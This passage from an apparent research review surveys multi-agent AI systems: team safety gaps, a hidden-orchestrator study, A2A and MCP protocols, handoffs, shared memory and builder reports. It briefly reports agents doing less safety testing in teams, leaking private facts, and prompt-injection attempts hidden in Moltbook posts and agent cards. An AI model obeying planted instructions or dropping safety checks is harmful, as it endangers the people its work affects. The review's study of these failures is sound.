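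The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these three behaviors explain. If teams score worse because they test, notice and fix less, the gap should shrink in a comparison of runs that match on all three. The table gives the average gain over the basic team, in percentage points, across the five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Sepsis, with the three behaviors held equal | News recommender |
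|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

The three behaviors account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, so diffusion of responsibility is a weaker explanation for the news result. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that they caused the difference.

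The safety lead is one coder who is responsible for the whole program and is allowed to change any file. The safety document states the system's safety requirements, and the project manager writes it before dividing the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, and its benefit probably came from making each coder more cautious. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement, although on the news task it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

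Giving all eight coders the same responsibility, with instructions to fix any safety problem in any part of the program, did not reliably work. Requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager and adding reviewers to check the safety of the whole system did not reliably work either. The safety lead seems to have done better because it was the only agent that could not leave the problem to another.

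Agents also differ in how readily they defer to one another. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) measured accuracy rather than ethics, and found that simulated colleagues reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy on programming tasks to as little as 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy never fell below 59% on any of the three sets of tasks, and the Claude model's did not change. A team of Claude agents can still have a safety gap, perhaps because an agent with a narrow subtask may never see a wrong answer to resist.

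### Orchestrators that the other agents can't see

An agent may also behave differently because of who appears to be in charge. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The hidden orchestrator's edits reached the other agents as announcements that "team policy" had changed. Half the groups also had a long list of ethical principles in their instructions. The study had 365 runs.

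In one part, the agents discussed increasingly coercive demands from an automated housing facility, ending with an order to choose someone to send out into the cold. Each agent could speak publicly or write a private monologue. Fukui combined three counts into a "dissociation index":

$$D = z(\text{private share}) + z(\text{protective words}) - z(\text{sexual words})$$

Each *z* is a value's distance from the average, in standard deviations, and the private share is the proportion of an agent's actions that were monologues. Among groups with the ethical principles, the index averaged 0.65 with a hidden orchestrator and −0.34 with a visible leader, a large and statistically clear difference.

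The meaning of this difference is much less clear. The hidden orchestrator was told that the others could not directly see its statements, which is a good reason to write privately. Monologues made up 44% of its actions, compared with 22% for a visible leader. If all five agents count equally, that gap accounts for about half the difference in private share between the two kinds of group. The index also counts protective language as a sign of dissociation, although the harm named in the paper's title is a loss of protective behavior.

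In the other part, agents reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. All 125 groups, whatever their structure, found at least one. Fukui concludes that hidden orchestration can distort agents' internal states without affecting their work, so tests of output alone would miss it. But the index and the error counts come from different tasks. The keyword scoring also registered at least one hit in all 60 reviews of a specification with no planted errors, so the 100% detection rate is weak evidence that the groups worked equally well.

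Fukui registered the hypotheses before analyzing any data, but after collecting all the data for the housing discussions. Those hypotheses did not include the finding about the orchestrator's own monologues, and all the main results come from one model. The study gives a reason to test whether hiding an orchestrator matters, but it doesn't show that hiding one makes a team's work more harmful.

### Testing agents one at a time

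A test of a single agent usually gives it the whole problem and measures what it decides. In a team, the same model may get only a request for a revenue forecast or one file of a program. We can't predict what it will do with a part from its good behavior on the whole problem, because the facts that would make it refuse may be missing. Testing each agent on its actual subtask wouldn't be enough either, since every forecast and file might be harmless by itself.

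In a blog post about their study, Shen and colleagues conclude that "single-agent safety results do not certify multi-agent deployments." Developers have been slow to test teams of agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson found almost no multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models.

The direct way to test a team is to give it and a single agent the same task many times and score the finished work. The worst runs matter as well as the average, so Srinivasan and colleagues also compared scores at the tenth percentile, the score that a tenth of runs fall below. The test also has to cover several kinds of task. Mythos Preview showed a gap of 3 points on the news recommender and 59 points on sepsis, so testing it only on the news recommender would have missed the larger gap.

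## What changes when the agents belong to different companies?

Testing a team of agents as a whole requires someone who can run all of them. A company that owns every agent can do this, but companies also let their agents deal with agents that belong to customers and suppliers. Each company can then read only its own agents' instructions and logs, and may not know which model the other side is using.

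### A hotel booking through three companies

In another invented example, the sports club needs hotel rooms for a tournament that the organizers might call off. The volunteer's agent passes the job to a travel firm's agent, which finds rooms for £1,150 and asks a payment firm's agent to take the money. The payment firm's agent replies that the club can have a full refund if it cancels by 1 May. The travel firm's agent then sends the volunteer's agent a confirmation with the hotel, the price and the word "refundable", but leaves out the deadline. The organizers call off the tournament on 3 May, the club cancels, and the payment firm refuses to refund the money.

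If all three parties keep complete logs, this is who has which record:

| Record | Club | Travel firm | Payment firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's conversation with the club's agent | yes | no | no |
| Messages between the club's agent and the travel firm's agent | yes | yes | no |
| Travel firm's agent: instructions, model version, working history | no | yes | no |
| Messages between the travel firm's agent and the payment firm's agent | no | yes | yes |
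| Payment firm's agent: instructions, model version, working history | no | no | yes |

The club's log contains the word "refundable" but no date. Perhaps the payment firm's agent never gave a deadline, or the travel firm's agent dropped it or sent it in an update that the club's agent missed. The payment firm could show from its own log that its agent gave the deadline. Only the travel firm's log can show whether its agent then passed the deadline on, and the travel firm has little reason to share a log that might make it liable for £1,150.

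If one company ran all the agents, an engineer could open all five records and search for the date. In Sheshanarayana and Goli's study, reviewers corrected most of their failed verdicts once the researchers restored the hidden steps. When the agents belong to different companies, no one has all the steps to restore. Even if the club and the payment firm pooled their logs, they would still lack the working history of the agent that dropped the date.

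### What A2A and MCP pass on

Agents from different companies need a common format for their messages. Google published one, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. More than 150 organizations now support it, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. A2A defines four main objects:

- **Agent card:** a file that describes an agent's skills, its address and how to log in.
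- **Task:** a piece of work with an ID, a status and sometimes a history.
- **Message:** text, files or data that one agent sends another during the work.
- **Artifact:** a finished output, such as the hotel confirmation.

A company that sends work to another company's agent does not get access to that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The card must give the agent's version, but it has no field for the agent's language model, and naming the company that runs the agent is optional. If the travel firm switched to a cheaper model that wrote shorter summaries, the club would not learn this from the card unless the firm chose to mention it.

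The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also has rules that affect the refund deadline. Results should go in artifacts, and clients must not treat messages as "a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". A client that loses its connection may miss status updates, and the remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history. The deadline was therefore safest in the confirmation. A2A allows the travel firm's agent to put it there, but the agent has to recognize that the deadline matters.

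When an agent needs a person's approval, it can pause the task and explain why, and each agent in a chain can pass the request up to the agent that gave it the task. Ghumare describes authorization requests as chaining in the same way as delegation. Such a request could have shown the volunteer the refund terms before the club paid. But the travel firm's agent would still have written the explanation that reached the club, and it could have left out the date there too.

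The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Suppose the travel firm's agent uses MCP to search another company's hotel database. The application running the agent is the host, and the program providing the database is a server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the context it needs. The hotel company therefore can't tell that the club may have to cancel unless the travel firm's agent includes this in its search.

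In July 2026, a new version of MCP removed sessions, so each request now has to make sense on its own. If a server needs to connect one call with another, it issues a reference that the client sends back with the next call. This makes the exchange simpler to run, but the agent has to include any earlier fact the server needs.

### Why companies keep their agents' workings private

In A2A, an "opaque" agent is one that does not expose its internal state. According to the specification, agents can work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". This wording allows companies to keep such information private but does not require them to.

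Opacity helps protect trade secrets. The travel firm's instructions, for example, might reveal which hotels pay it the highest commission. Opacity also helps protect privacy, since an agent's memory may contain personal details that the other company doesn't need. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives both reasons. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* adds that opacity fits the usual security arrangement between a client and a server, and tells companies to avoid exchanging sensitive information unnecessarily.

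Sharing everything would create security problems. Ghumare warns that if agents pass a password or access token along a chain, every agent in the chain can read it. Text from outside can also contain malicious instructions. Attackers have hidden them in agent card descriptions, which enter the context of the agent that reads the card.

These are good reasons to protect an agent's instructions and working history, but none of them applies to the refund deadline, which is a term of the club's own purchase. The travel firm's agent could have included the deadline and still kept its instructions and history private. Keeping them private only makes it harder for the club to find out how the agent came to omit the deadline.

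### Can a trace follow a request across companies?

Tracing standards can carry an identifier across companies, but the identifier contains much less information than the record. It is called a trace ID, and it marks all the steps in one request. A2A's documentation recommends passing it in a standard web header and logging it on both sides. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) added conventions for carrying the same information. AG2 is a framework for building agents, and its documentation, *Tracing Remote Agents*, describes how the header lets developers see the steps on both sides of an A2A call in one view.

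A single view requires both sides to send their records to a system that the reader can open. This is routine within a company but requires an agreement between companies. For example, an A2A extension from the vendor Aion sends the trace ID to the other agent, which should not return tracing data in its reply. Instead, the two sides should match their records in a shared logging system.

For the hotel booking, all three logs might contain the same trace ID. The club could quote it when asking the travel firm for the relevant entries, and the firm could find them quickly, but it could refuse to share them. Even a cooperative firm's records may have gaps, because one request can pass through A2A and then through MCP to a tool, and Ghumare notes that developers record each layer separately. Payment authorization happens outside A2A, which adds another set of records.

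MCP is phasing out its logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to a client. The recommended replacements are the server's error output or OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording traces. The old feature will keep working for at least a year. After that, unless two companies share a tracing system, a server's logs will mostly stay with the company that runs the server.

### From one organization to several

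Most advice on managing teams of agents assumes that one organization controls all of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization Gradient Institute, makes this assumption explicitly and leaves agents controlled by different organizations to future work. It lists six kinds of failure, including communication failures in which agents lose or misread information, and recommends testing in stages, from simulations to limited use.

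Gradient Institute took up that work in a second report, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned and published in August 2026. It sorts systems by how much governance their agents share:

- **Singular governance:** one organization controls every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organizations accept common rules, such as the terms of a marketplace.
- **Open environments:** agents meet without any common authority.

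The hotel booking is federated if the three parties have agreed on rules for their agents, and open if they haven't. A company can also change category without noticing. The department warns that a service built for human customers gains an agent the company doesn't control as soon as a customer sends one.

Staged testing is much harder when other organizations are involved, because a company can't put their agents in its own test environment. It can build stand-ins, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the real agents work. The department suggests that organizations with common rules provide a shared test environment and require members to use it.

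Two companies can also use the same form but understand a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently, which the department calls "semantic divergence". If a club takes "refundable" to mean money back and a travel firm takes it to mean a credit note, an agent can receive the word exactly as it was sent and still misunderstand it.

Mistakes between companies are also harder to undo. In one of the department's examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then realizes during a several-day negotiation that it meant $10,000. It corrects the limit in its own system, but the agent checked its limit only at the start, so the correction never enters its context and it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The seller now has a commitment, so the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

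### Proposals for identifying agents and joining their records

The department calls it a "broken attribution chain" when companies can't join their logs to reconstruct what happened. To fix this, it proposes starting with a shared identity system that links each agent to a responsible person or organization. Each company would then sign the record of its own agents' actions, and a shared log would make later changes detectable.

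A signature proves that a company stands by its account of an action, but not that the action took place. Suppose the payment firm signs a record in which its agent sent the deadline, and the travel firm signs one in which the deadline never arrived. The club would know that the accounts conflict but would still have to work out which one was wrong.

Another of the department's proposals might have prevented the dispute. It would have each side restate the terms in a fixed format before the agents commit to a deal. If that format had included a field for the refund deadline, the club's agent would have had to leave it blank and could have asked about it before paying.

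Parts of an identity system already exist. A2A cards can include a digital signature, which shows that the card has not changed since it was signed. The card's reader must still decide whether to trust whoever holds the signing key, and Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry for finding agents. The department adds that vendors may build identity systems that don't work together, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

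Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank recognize that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. A bank would still need other records to find out what the agent knew about the refund.

Contracts could cover some of the gaps in the technology. Under A2A's specification, a client can rely on the other agent to keep important messages only if the two sides have separately agreed to this. The club or its software provider could ask for such a term, along with a right to see the log entries for a disputed booking. The department's options include clauses on resolving disputes, a waiting period before a transaction becomes final, and a duty to report incidents to the other members. Reporting would help when a failure surfaces at one company and the others don't know about it.

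The department presents these controls as options that could work in principle, not as policy recommendations, and leaves each organization to judge their cost and value. Its descriptions therefore don't show what share of lost facts signed logs or reporting duties would recover.

### What has happened so far

There is little evidence of ordinary information loss between different companies' agents, partly because few companies connect their agents to each other yet. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Gradient Institute found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare even within organizations, apart from programming tools that start their own subagents. Agents that deal with other companies often deal with a person there. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate on Walmart's behalf with suppliers that are still represented by people. Some customer-service systems pass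 work between agents inside one company, but they usually hand over the original request in full, which makes misunderstanding unlikely.

The main documented case across organizations involves attacks on agents that read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A risk assessment found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for these agents in posts, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. A separate disclosure found that anyone could edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after a company had checked it. The 506 figure counts attempts, not successful attacks, and doesn't measure how often a well-behaved agent omits something like a refund date.

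In one case of honest error, agents in a public experiment shared a file system. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, one agent invented a contact list, and another created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted. They tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Because the file system was shared, people could at least inspect the file behind the false belief. They might not have been able to do so if the file system had belonged to another company.

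Failures between companies may also be more common than the few documented cases suggest, because the people affected may not recognize them. In the hotel booking, the travel firm's log shows a completed sale, and the payment firm's log shows a correctly applied deadline. The club's refused refund looks like an ordinary dispute with a travel firm. None of the three has an obvious reason to report that an agent lost a fact.

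## How much do shared memory, blackboards and structured handoffs recover?

When one company runs every agent, it can decide what they pass on and which records they share. Builders use three main designs to recover facts that ordinary messages lose: forms with required fields, stores that agents can search, and blackboards (shared workspaces where agents post findings and pick up work).

### Forms with required fields

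In a typed handoff, one agent fills in a form that the next agent works from. A designer chooses the fields and the type of answer each accepts, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. If a field is empty or has the wrong type of answer, software returns the form to the first agent.

For the club's minibus, the researcher could have filled in a form with fields for the model, the price, whether the price includes tax, the delivery date and any assumptions. If the orchestrator had passed the form on to the writer, the writer would have received the tax note and probably the 20,000 km assumption behind the fuel bill. The form would still have left out the bus's weight, because someone designing a form for purchases in general wouldn't know about this club's insurer.

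Software can fill in some fields of a handoff note without relying on an agent's judgment. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, software copied the changed files and the latest test command from the logs. A successor started with a median of 10,000 characters of text when given these notes, 9,800 when given a free-form summary and 87,000 when given the full trace.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared forms with free text on 48 invented office tasks. Only the orchestrator read the request, which mixed two mandatory requirements with preferences and background. Two workers proposed settings, and a final agent combined them into a decision.

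The most elaborate handoff was a list of requirements. For each one, the orchestrator quoted the request and added a condition that code could test, such as "weight at most 3,500 kg". Software discarded any item whose quotation wasn't in the request and tested the final decision against the rest. If the decision failed, the final agent could correct it once, and if it failed again, the system refused to act.

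These results are for Qwen3-8B, a small model, with the handoff at full length and after another model had shortened it to at most 120 words. In the remaining runs, the system took no action.

| Handoff | Right, full length | Wrong, full length | Right, shortened | Wrong, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Form | 43.8% | 56.2% | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Form, with a model checking the decision | 35.4% | 18.8% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
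| Requirement list, with code checking the decision | 47.9% | 14.6% | 41.7% | 14.6% |

With the form alone, the system got three more tasks right than with free text at full length, and nine more after shortening. Checking prevented far more wrong decisions, but mostly by stopping the system from acting. Two larger models went wrong on only 2.8% and 8.3% of tasks with the plain form, and did slightly worse with a signed version of the checked list (11.1% and 16.7%). Chen and colleagues did not test whether those differences could be due to chance.

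Code can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the list, and Qwen3-8B extracted only 85% of the requirements correctly. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no wrong decision passed the check. Sun and colleagues gave their four-field repair the same advantage by filling in the fields themselves.

### Facts that arrive without their conditions

A handoff can keep a fact and lose the conditions on its use. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured how often this happens in 36 invented scenarios from areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. For example, someone who has an appointment with an immigration lawyer wants the meeting coordinator to know only that they are unavailable. The scenarios contain 72 conditions of four types:

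- **Audience:** who may receive a fact.
- **Disclosure:** what to leave out of a report.
- **Uncertainty:** that something is probable but not confirmed.
- **Ownership:** that someone shared a fact privately.

The scenarios also cover four kinds of handoff, in which an agent writes a summary, forwards the transcript to a separate summarizer, retrieves the transcript from shared memory, or writes a report directly for its audience. For each scenario, the researchers tried five formats: free text, short free text, free text with an instruction to keep the conditions, a template with fixed sections, and a typed schema with separate fields for facts, conditions and context.

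A judging model scored each condition 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if the handoff paraphrased it, 0.35 if the handoff weakened it and 0 if it was missing from the handoff. The last column below comes from a separate test on PrivacyLens, a collection of 493 single-agent traces made by other researchers.

| Format | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B | PrivacyLens traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
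| Free text | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Short free text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Instruction to keep conditions | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Template with sections | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Typed schema | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Every format kept the facts, scoring at least 0.95 throughout. The sectioned template kept conditions most reliably. The typed schema did worse than a plain instruction with all three models, although it did slightly better on the PrivacyLens traces. It also produced very long handoffs, about 8.5 times the length of the original with GPT-5-mini.

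The high scores in the first three columns warrant some caution because the scenarios' transcripts average only 29 words and most handoffs were longer than the original transcript. On the PrivacyLens traces, free-text handoffs shortened the material by 45% and lost about half the score for conditions. In 41% of handoffs from those traces, nearly all the facts survived but the conditions scored below 0.7.

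The kind of handoff made less difference. Transcripts retrieved from memory kept conditions best (0.98 with GPT-5-mini and 0.91 with DeepSeek), and reports kept them worst (0.94 and 0.84). Each kind used different scenarios, which may explain some of the gap.

A 25-word limit lowered the score for conditions to between 0.56 and 0.69 across the three models, while the score for facts stayed above 0.97. With GPT-5-mini under this limit, disclosure and audience conditions scored 0.87 and 0.81, but uncertainty scored 0.48 and ownership 0.29. A guess can therefore reach the next agent as an established fact, which does harm even when none of the information is private.

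Wang and colleagues then tested what an agent does with a private fact when the condition on sharing it is missing or vague. GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 runs with no condition, and in 35 when the handoff said only to use discretion. The count fell to 6 with the wording "Please consider not disclosing" and to 2 with a direct prohibition.

They also attached a list of permitted audiences to each fact. With correct lists, neither of the two main models disclosed anything in 48 runs. With reversed lists, the models disclosed private facts in 44 and 38 runs. The lists came from the researchers' annotations. An explicit condition in ordinary words worked about as well, so a clear and correct condition mattered more than the typed format around it.

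### Stores that agents search

A shared store lets agents look up a fact after the agent that found it has finished. An agent saves each result with a short label, and other agents see or search the labels and open the full entry if it looks useful. If the club's researcher had saved the dealer's page, the writer could have searched for the price and found the tax footnote that compaction had removed from the orchestrator's context.

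In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a store for agents working on the same question in parallel. When an agent's context reaches a set size, a separate model writes a note on what the agent established, tried and ruled out. The store also keeps the original text. Another agent can ask a question about a note, and the model answers from the original. Details left out of the note are still available, much as they were to writers with the full record in Liu's relays.

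The researchers compared this store with teams of the same size, two agents, led by a planner or a lead agent. These are average scores on two web-research benchmarks and a set of expert questions:

| System | Qwen3.5-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Planner divides the work and merges the results | 48.5 | 57.3 |
| Lead agent creates and assigns subagents | 49.0 | 57.6 |
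| Shared store | 54.4 | 65.0 |

The store beat both kinds of orchestration by 5 to 8 points. Part of this gain may come from training, because Hu and colleagues trained the store's model to help agents succeed. Each agent also worked on the whole question, so the store pooled several attempts at it. The result may not carry over to teams that divide a task into parts.

Saving everything to a shared store can be worse than having no store. Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Share*, gave three parallel teams a store in which each entry was labelled with a summary of 15 to 20 words. With GPT-5.1 and no store, the teams scored 24.0% on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, and 47.9% on GAIA, a set of general research tasks. Saving every step lowered the scores to 23.0% and 44.2%. Using a small trained model to choose what to save raised them to 26.7% and 49.1%.

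That model still stored about 85% of the steps, so the gain came from leaving out a fairly small share. On GAIA, the gain was two more tasks out of 165. The time savings were clearer. Teams could reuse each other's results, which cut the average AssistantBench task from 1,389 seconds to 882.

A store can also record what didn't work. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a search system that logs failed queries, inaccessible sources and rejected claims, counts how often each failure recurs, and warns agents not to retry. The system locks the store during updates so that an agent can't read new evidence alongside an outdated list of tasks.

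### Blackboards

The blackboard comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program of the 1970s that kept the solution so far in a shared data structure. Independent specialist modules monitored this structure and added partial solutions. For example, one module might propose words that fit the sounds, and another might rule out ungrammatical sequences. A control mechanism chose which module ran next. Engineers later used the design to interpret sonar signals.

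In the minibus example, the orchestrator would post the club's three conditions, and the researcher would post the price, the tax footnote and the weight of 3.8 tonnes. An agent checking for insurance problems could then compare the weight with the 3.5-tonne limit, which no agent in the original team could do.

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) closely follows the original blackboard design. Its agents have no private memory and communicate only through the board. A language model reads the board and chooses which agent acts next. One agent criticizes messages, and another looks for contradictions and so could detect that two agents had assumed different mileages.

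Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, use the board mainly to ask for help:

1. Before any question arrives, a model sorts a large collection of data files into groups, and a helper agent studies each group.
2. The main agent posts a request that describes the data it needs, without naming a helper.
3. Each helper decides whether it can contribute, and if so posts where the files are and how to read them.
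4. The main agent reads the replies, which the other helpers can't see, and decides what to use.

In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they identified every file the question required.

The comparison system had the same helpers, but its orchestrator assigned work to them by name. The blackboard raised the average scores of four models from 2025 by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 24.0% to 28.5% overall, and from 8.5% to 18.0% on astronomy questions, which had 1,556 files to choose from. Salemi and colleagues attribute the gain to helpers choosing their own work, since an orchestrator rarely knows exactly what each one has read. On a sample of 50 questions, the blackboard cost about 1.8 times as much as the orchestrator.

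A helper in this system replies only to requests. If the main agent doesn't request a vehicle's weight, the helper with the specifications won't provide it. The fixed protocol on HiddenBench avoided this problem by making every agent share facts whether or not they were requested.

### False, outdated and private entries

A shared store spreads errors as easily as facts. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six agents write to a store over six rounds, then had a separate agent answer questions using only the store. When the store contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time. This is about what one would expect, because the scenarios were fictional and the agent had no other source.

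Keeping false claims out of shared memory is harder. An agent that reads an entry and restates it looks like a second source, so counting sources can mislead. A rule that required two independent sources accepted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones. When Claude Opus 5 judged claims written by agents running the same model, it accepted 47% of false claims and 44% of true ones.

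A rule that accepted only up-to-date, authoritative sources did best. The answering agent gave the false answer in 6% to 9% of cases, compared with 32% to 47% when the store accepted everything. But the rule never led to a correct answer in scenarios that combined a background fact with a later one. It also relied on the stated type of each source, so a false claim labeled as authoritative could get through.

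Entries can also go out of date or lose their history. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) warns that agents sharing a store without coordination overwrite each other's entries and read old versions. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a commercial memory service and found that it could remove duplicates before checking for contradictions. Such a system might delete "£41,000 excluding tax" as a duplicate of "£41,000" before the slower check compared them.

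Private material can also carry over from one task to the next. Mazumder and colleagues marked strings as private in one task and looked for exact copies in a later task in the same session. Between 2.6% and 4.9% of the strings reappeared, depending on the model. The test used sessions rather than a searchable store, but a store that outlives a task has the same risk. *MAP-Graph* (2026) proposes recording the owner, permitted readers and source of every entry, because matching text alone doesn't show whether an agent may read an entry or whether someone has withdrawn its source.

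### Knowing to look

A stored fact helps only if an agent opens the entry that contains it. Even when Fioresi and colleagues saved every step, the teams opened only 26% of the entries. Many of the unopened entries were probably useless, but an agent can't tell whether an entry is useful if its label leaves out the important detail. For example, a writer who sees the label "minibus specifications" has no reason to suspect a problem with the insurance.

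Agents sometimes use a store without being told that it is shared. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), groups of four found and used each other's results within 20 steps. How often they wrote to the store varied widely. GPT-6 Astra wrote in all 50 runs when the task included a clause about rechecking, and in about half without it, while Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in at most 13. The agents wrote just as often when no other agent could see the store. When they read from it, they looked up a variable the task had named, so they already knew what to look for.

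Searching stored memory can also return a fact without its condition. Wang and colleagues passed information through three handoffs in 12 scenarios. When agents recalled only part of the stored memory, the score for conditions fell by 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek. When agents had all of it, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

### Which losses each design addresses

The comparisons with orchestrators measured task scores and didn't count lost facts, so they don't show what share of the losses a store or blackboard recovers. The table is based on how each design works and where it failed in these tests.

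| Design | Loss it addresses | Loss it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Form with required fields | An agent leaves out something the designer expected others to need | Facts that have no field, and fields with wrong answers |
| Requirement list checked by code | The final decision breaks a listed requirement | Requirements that are missing from the list or that code can't test |
| Searchable store | A summary drops a fact, or the agent that knew it has finished | Facts that nobody saves or looks for, and false entries that everyone can read |
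| Blackboard for requests | The orchestrator doesn't know which agent has a fact | Questions that nobody thinks to ask |
| Blackboard for all findings | Two agents each have half of what would reveal a problem | Facts that agents don't post, and connections that no agent makes |
| Full shared history | A fact never reaches an agent's context | Facts that an agent overlooks in a long and cluttered context |

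## What have builders reported, and when does a single agent do better?

A single agent doesn't need forms or shared stores to pass facts on, because everything it reads goes into one history. In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, told developers not to build multi-agent systems, and Anthropic described the multi-agent system behind its research feature. The two accounts were published a day apart and seemed to disagree about when to give up the advantage of a single history.

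### Two accounts from June 2025

Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines splitting the task of cloning the game Flappy Bird between subagents. One has to make a moving background with green pipes, and another a bird that flies up and down. The first misreads its task and builds something like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original game. A final agent then has to combine the two.

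Sending both subagents the full history would help with the misreading. But the bird and the background could still have different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. Yan explains that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that draws a bird chooses a style, even if it never mentions style in a message. The two mileages in the club's minibus report had the same cause.

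Yan also cites programming tools, many of which in 2024 had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file from that description. The small model often made the wrong edit when the description was slightly ambiguous, and by mid-2025 a single model more often did both steps. Yan therefore recommends one agent with one continuous context by default, plus a model that compresses the history for very long tasks.

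Anthropic reported success with a different kind of work, research. On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Much of this gain may have come from extra computation. In Anthropic's data, agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic does not report how well a single agent would have done with as many tokens as the team.

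The account also describes failures. Vague briefs, such as the one about the semiconductor shortage, led to gaps and duplicated searches. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic responded by telling the lead agent to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

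Anthropic also recommends having subagents save their results to files and send the lead agent only a reference, to avoid a "game of telephone". The full result then remains available even if the lead agent summarizes it badly.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Yan saw a use for subagents that only answer questions, and Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for teams of agents because the parts of a task depend on one another.

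### What the companies said in 2026

By January 2026, Anthropic was warning developers against unnecessary teams of agents. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes developers who spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. In the company's tests, teams typically used three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. In one experiment, a team of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

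Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) described how an orchestrator can become a bottleneck. For example, one subagent might review a program's security while another reviews its architecture. If the first finds a flaw in how users log in, the orchestrator has to recognize that the flaw affects the other review and pass the finding on. Anthropic warns that critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

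Cognition has become more favorable to multi-agent systems. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that some teams of agents now work well if only one agent makes changes and the others advise or review. Cognition's reviewer agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with Devin beforehand. Yan doesn't say how many of the reviewer's reports are false alarms.

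Devin can also manage other Devins on a large job, but getting this to work took Cognition more effort than it expected. Managers assumed the agents under them had the same information they did, and gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well. Agents also didn't pass on messages meant for the rest of the team, which Yan attributes to training that never required it. This explanation fits the suggestion that models learn too little about working in groups, but it is a builder's judgment, not a test result.

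### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes a much larger team, in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They had no orchestrator, so each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder and left notes for whichever agent came next. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

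The work was easy to divide at first because each agent could pick a different failing test. But the kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

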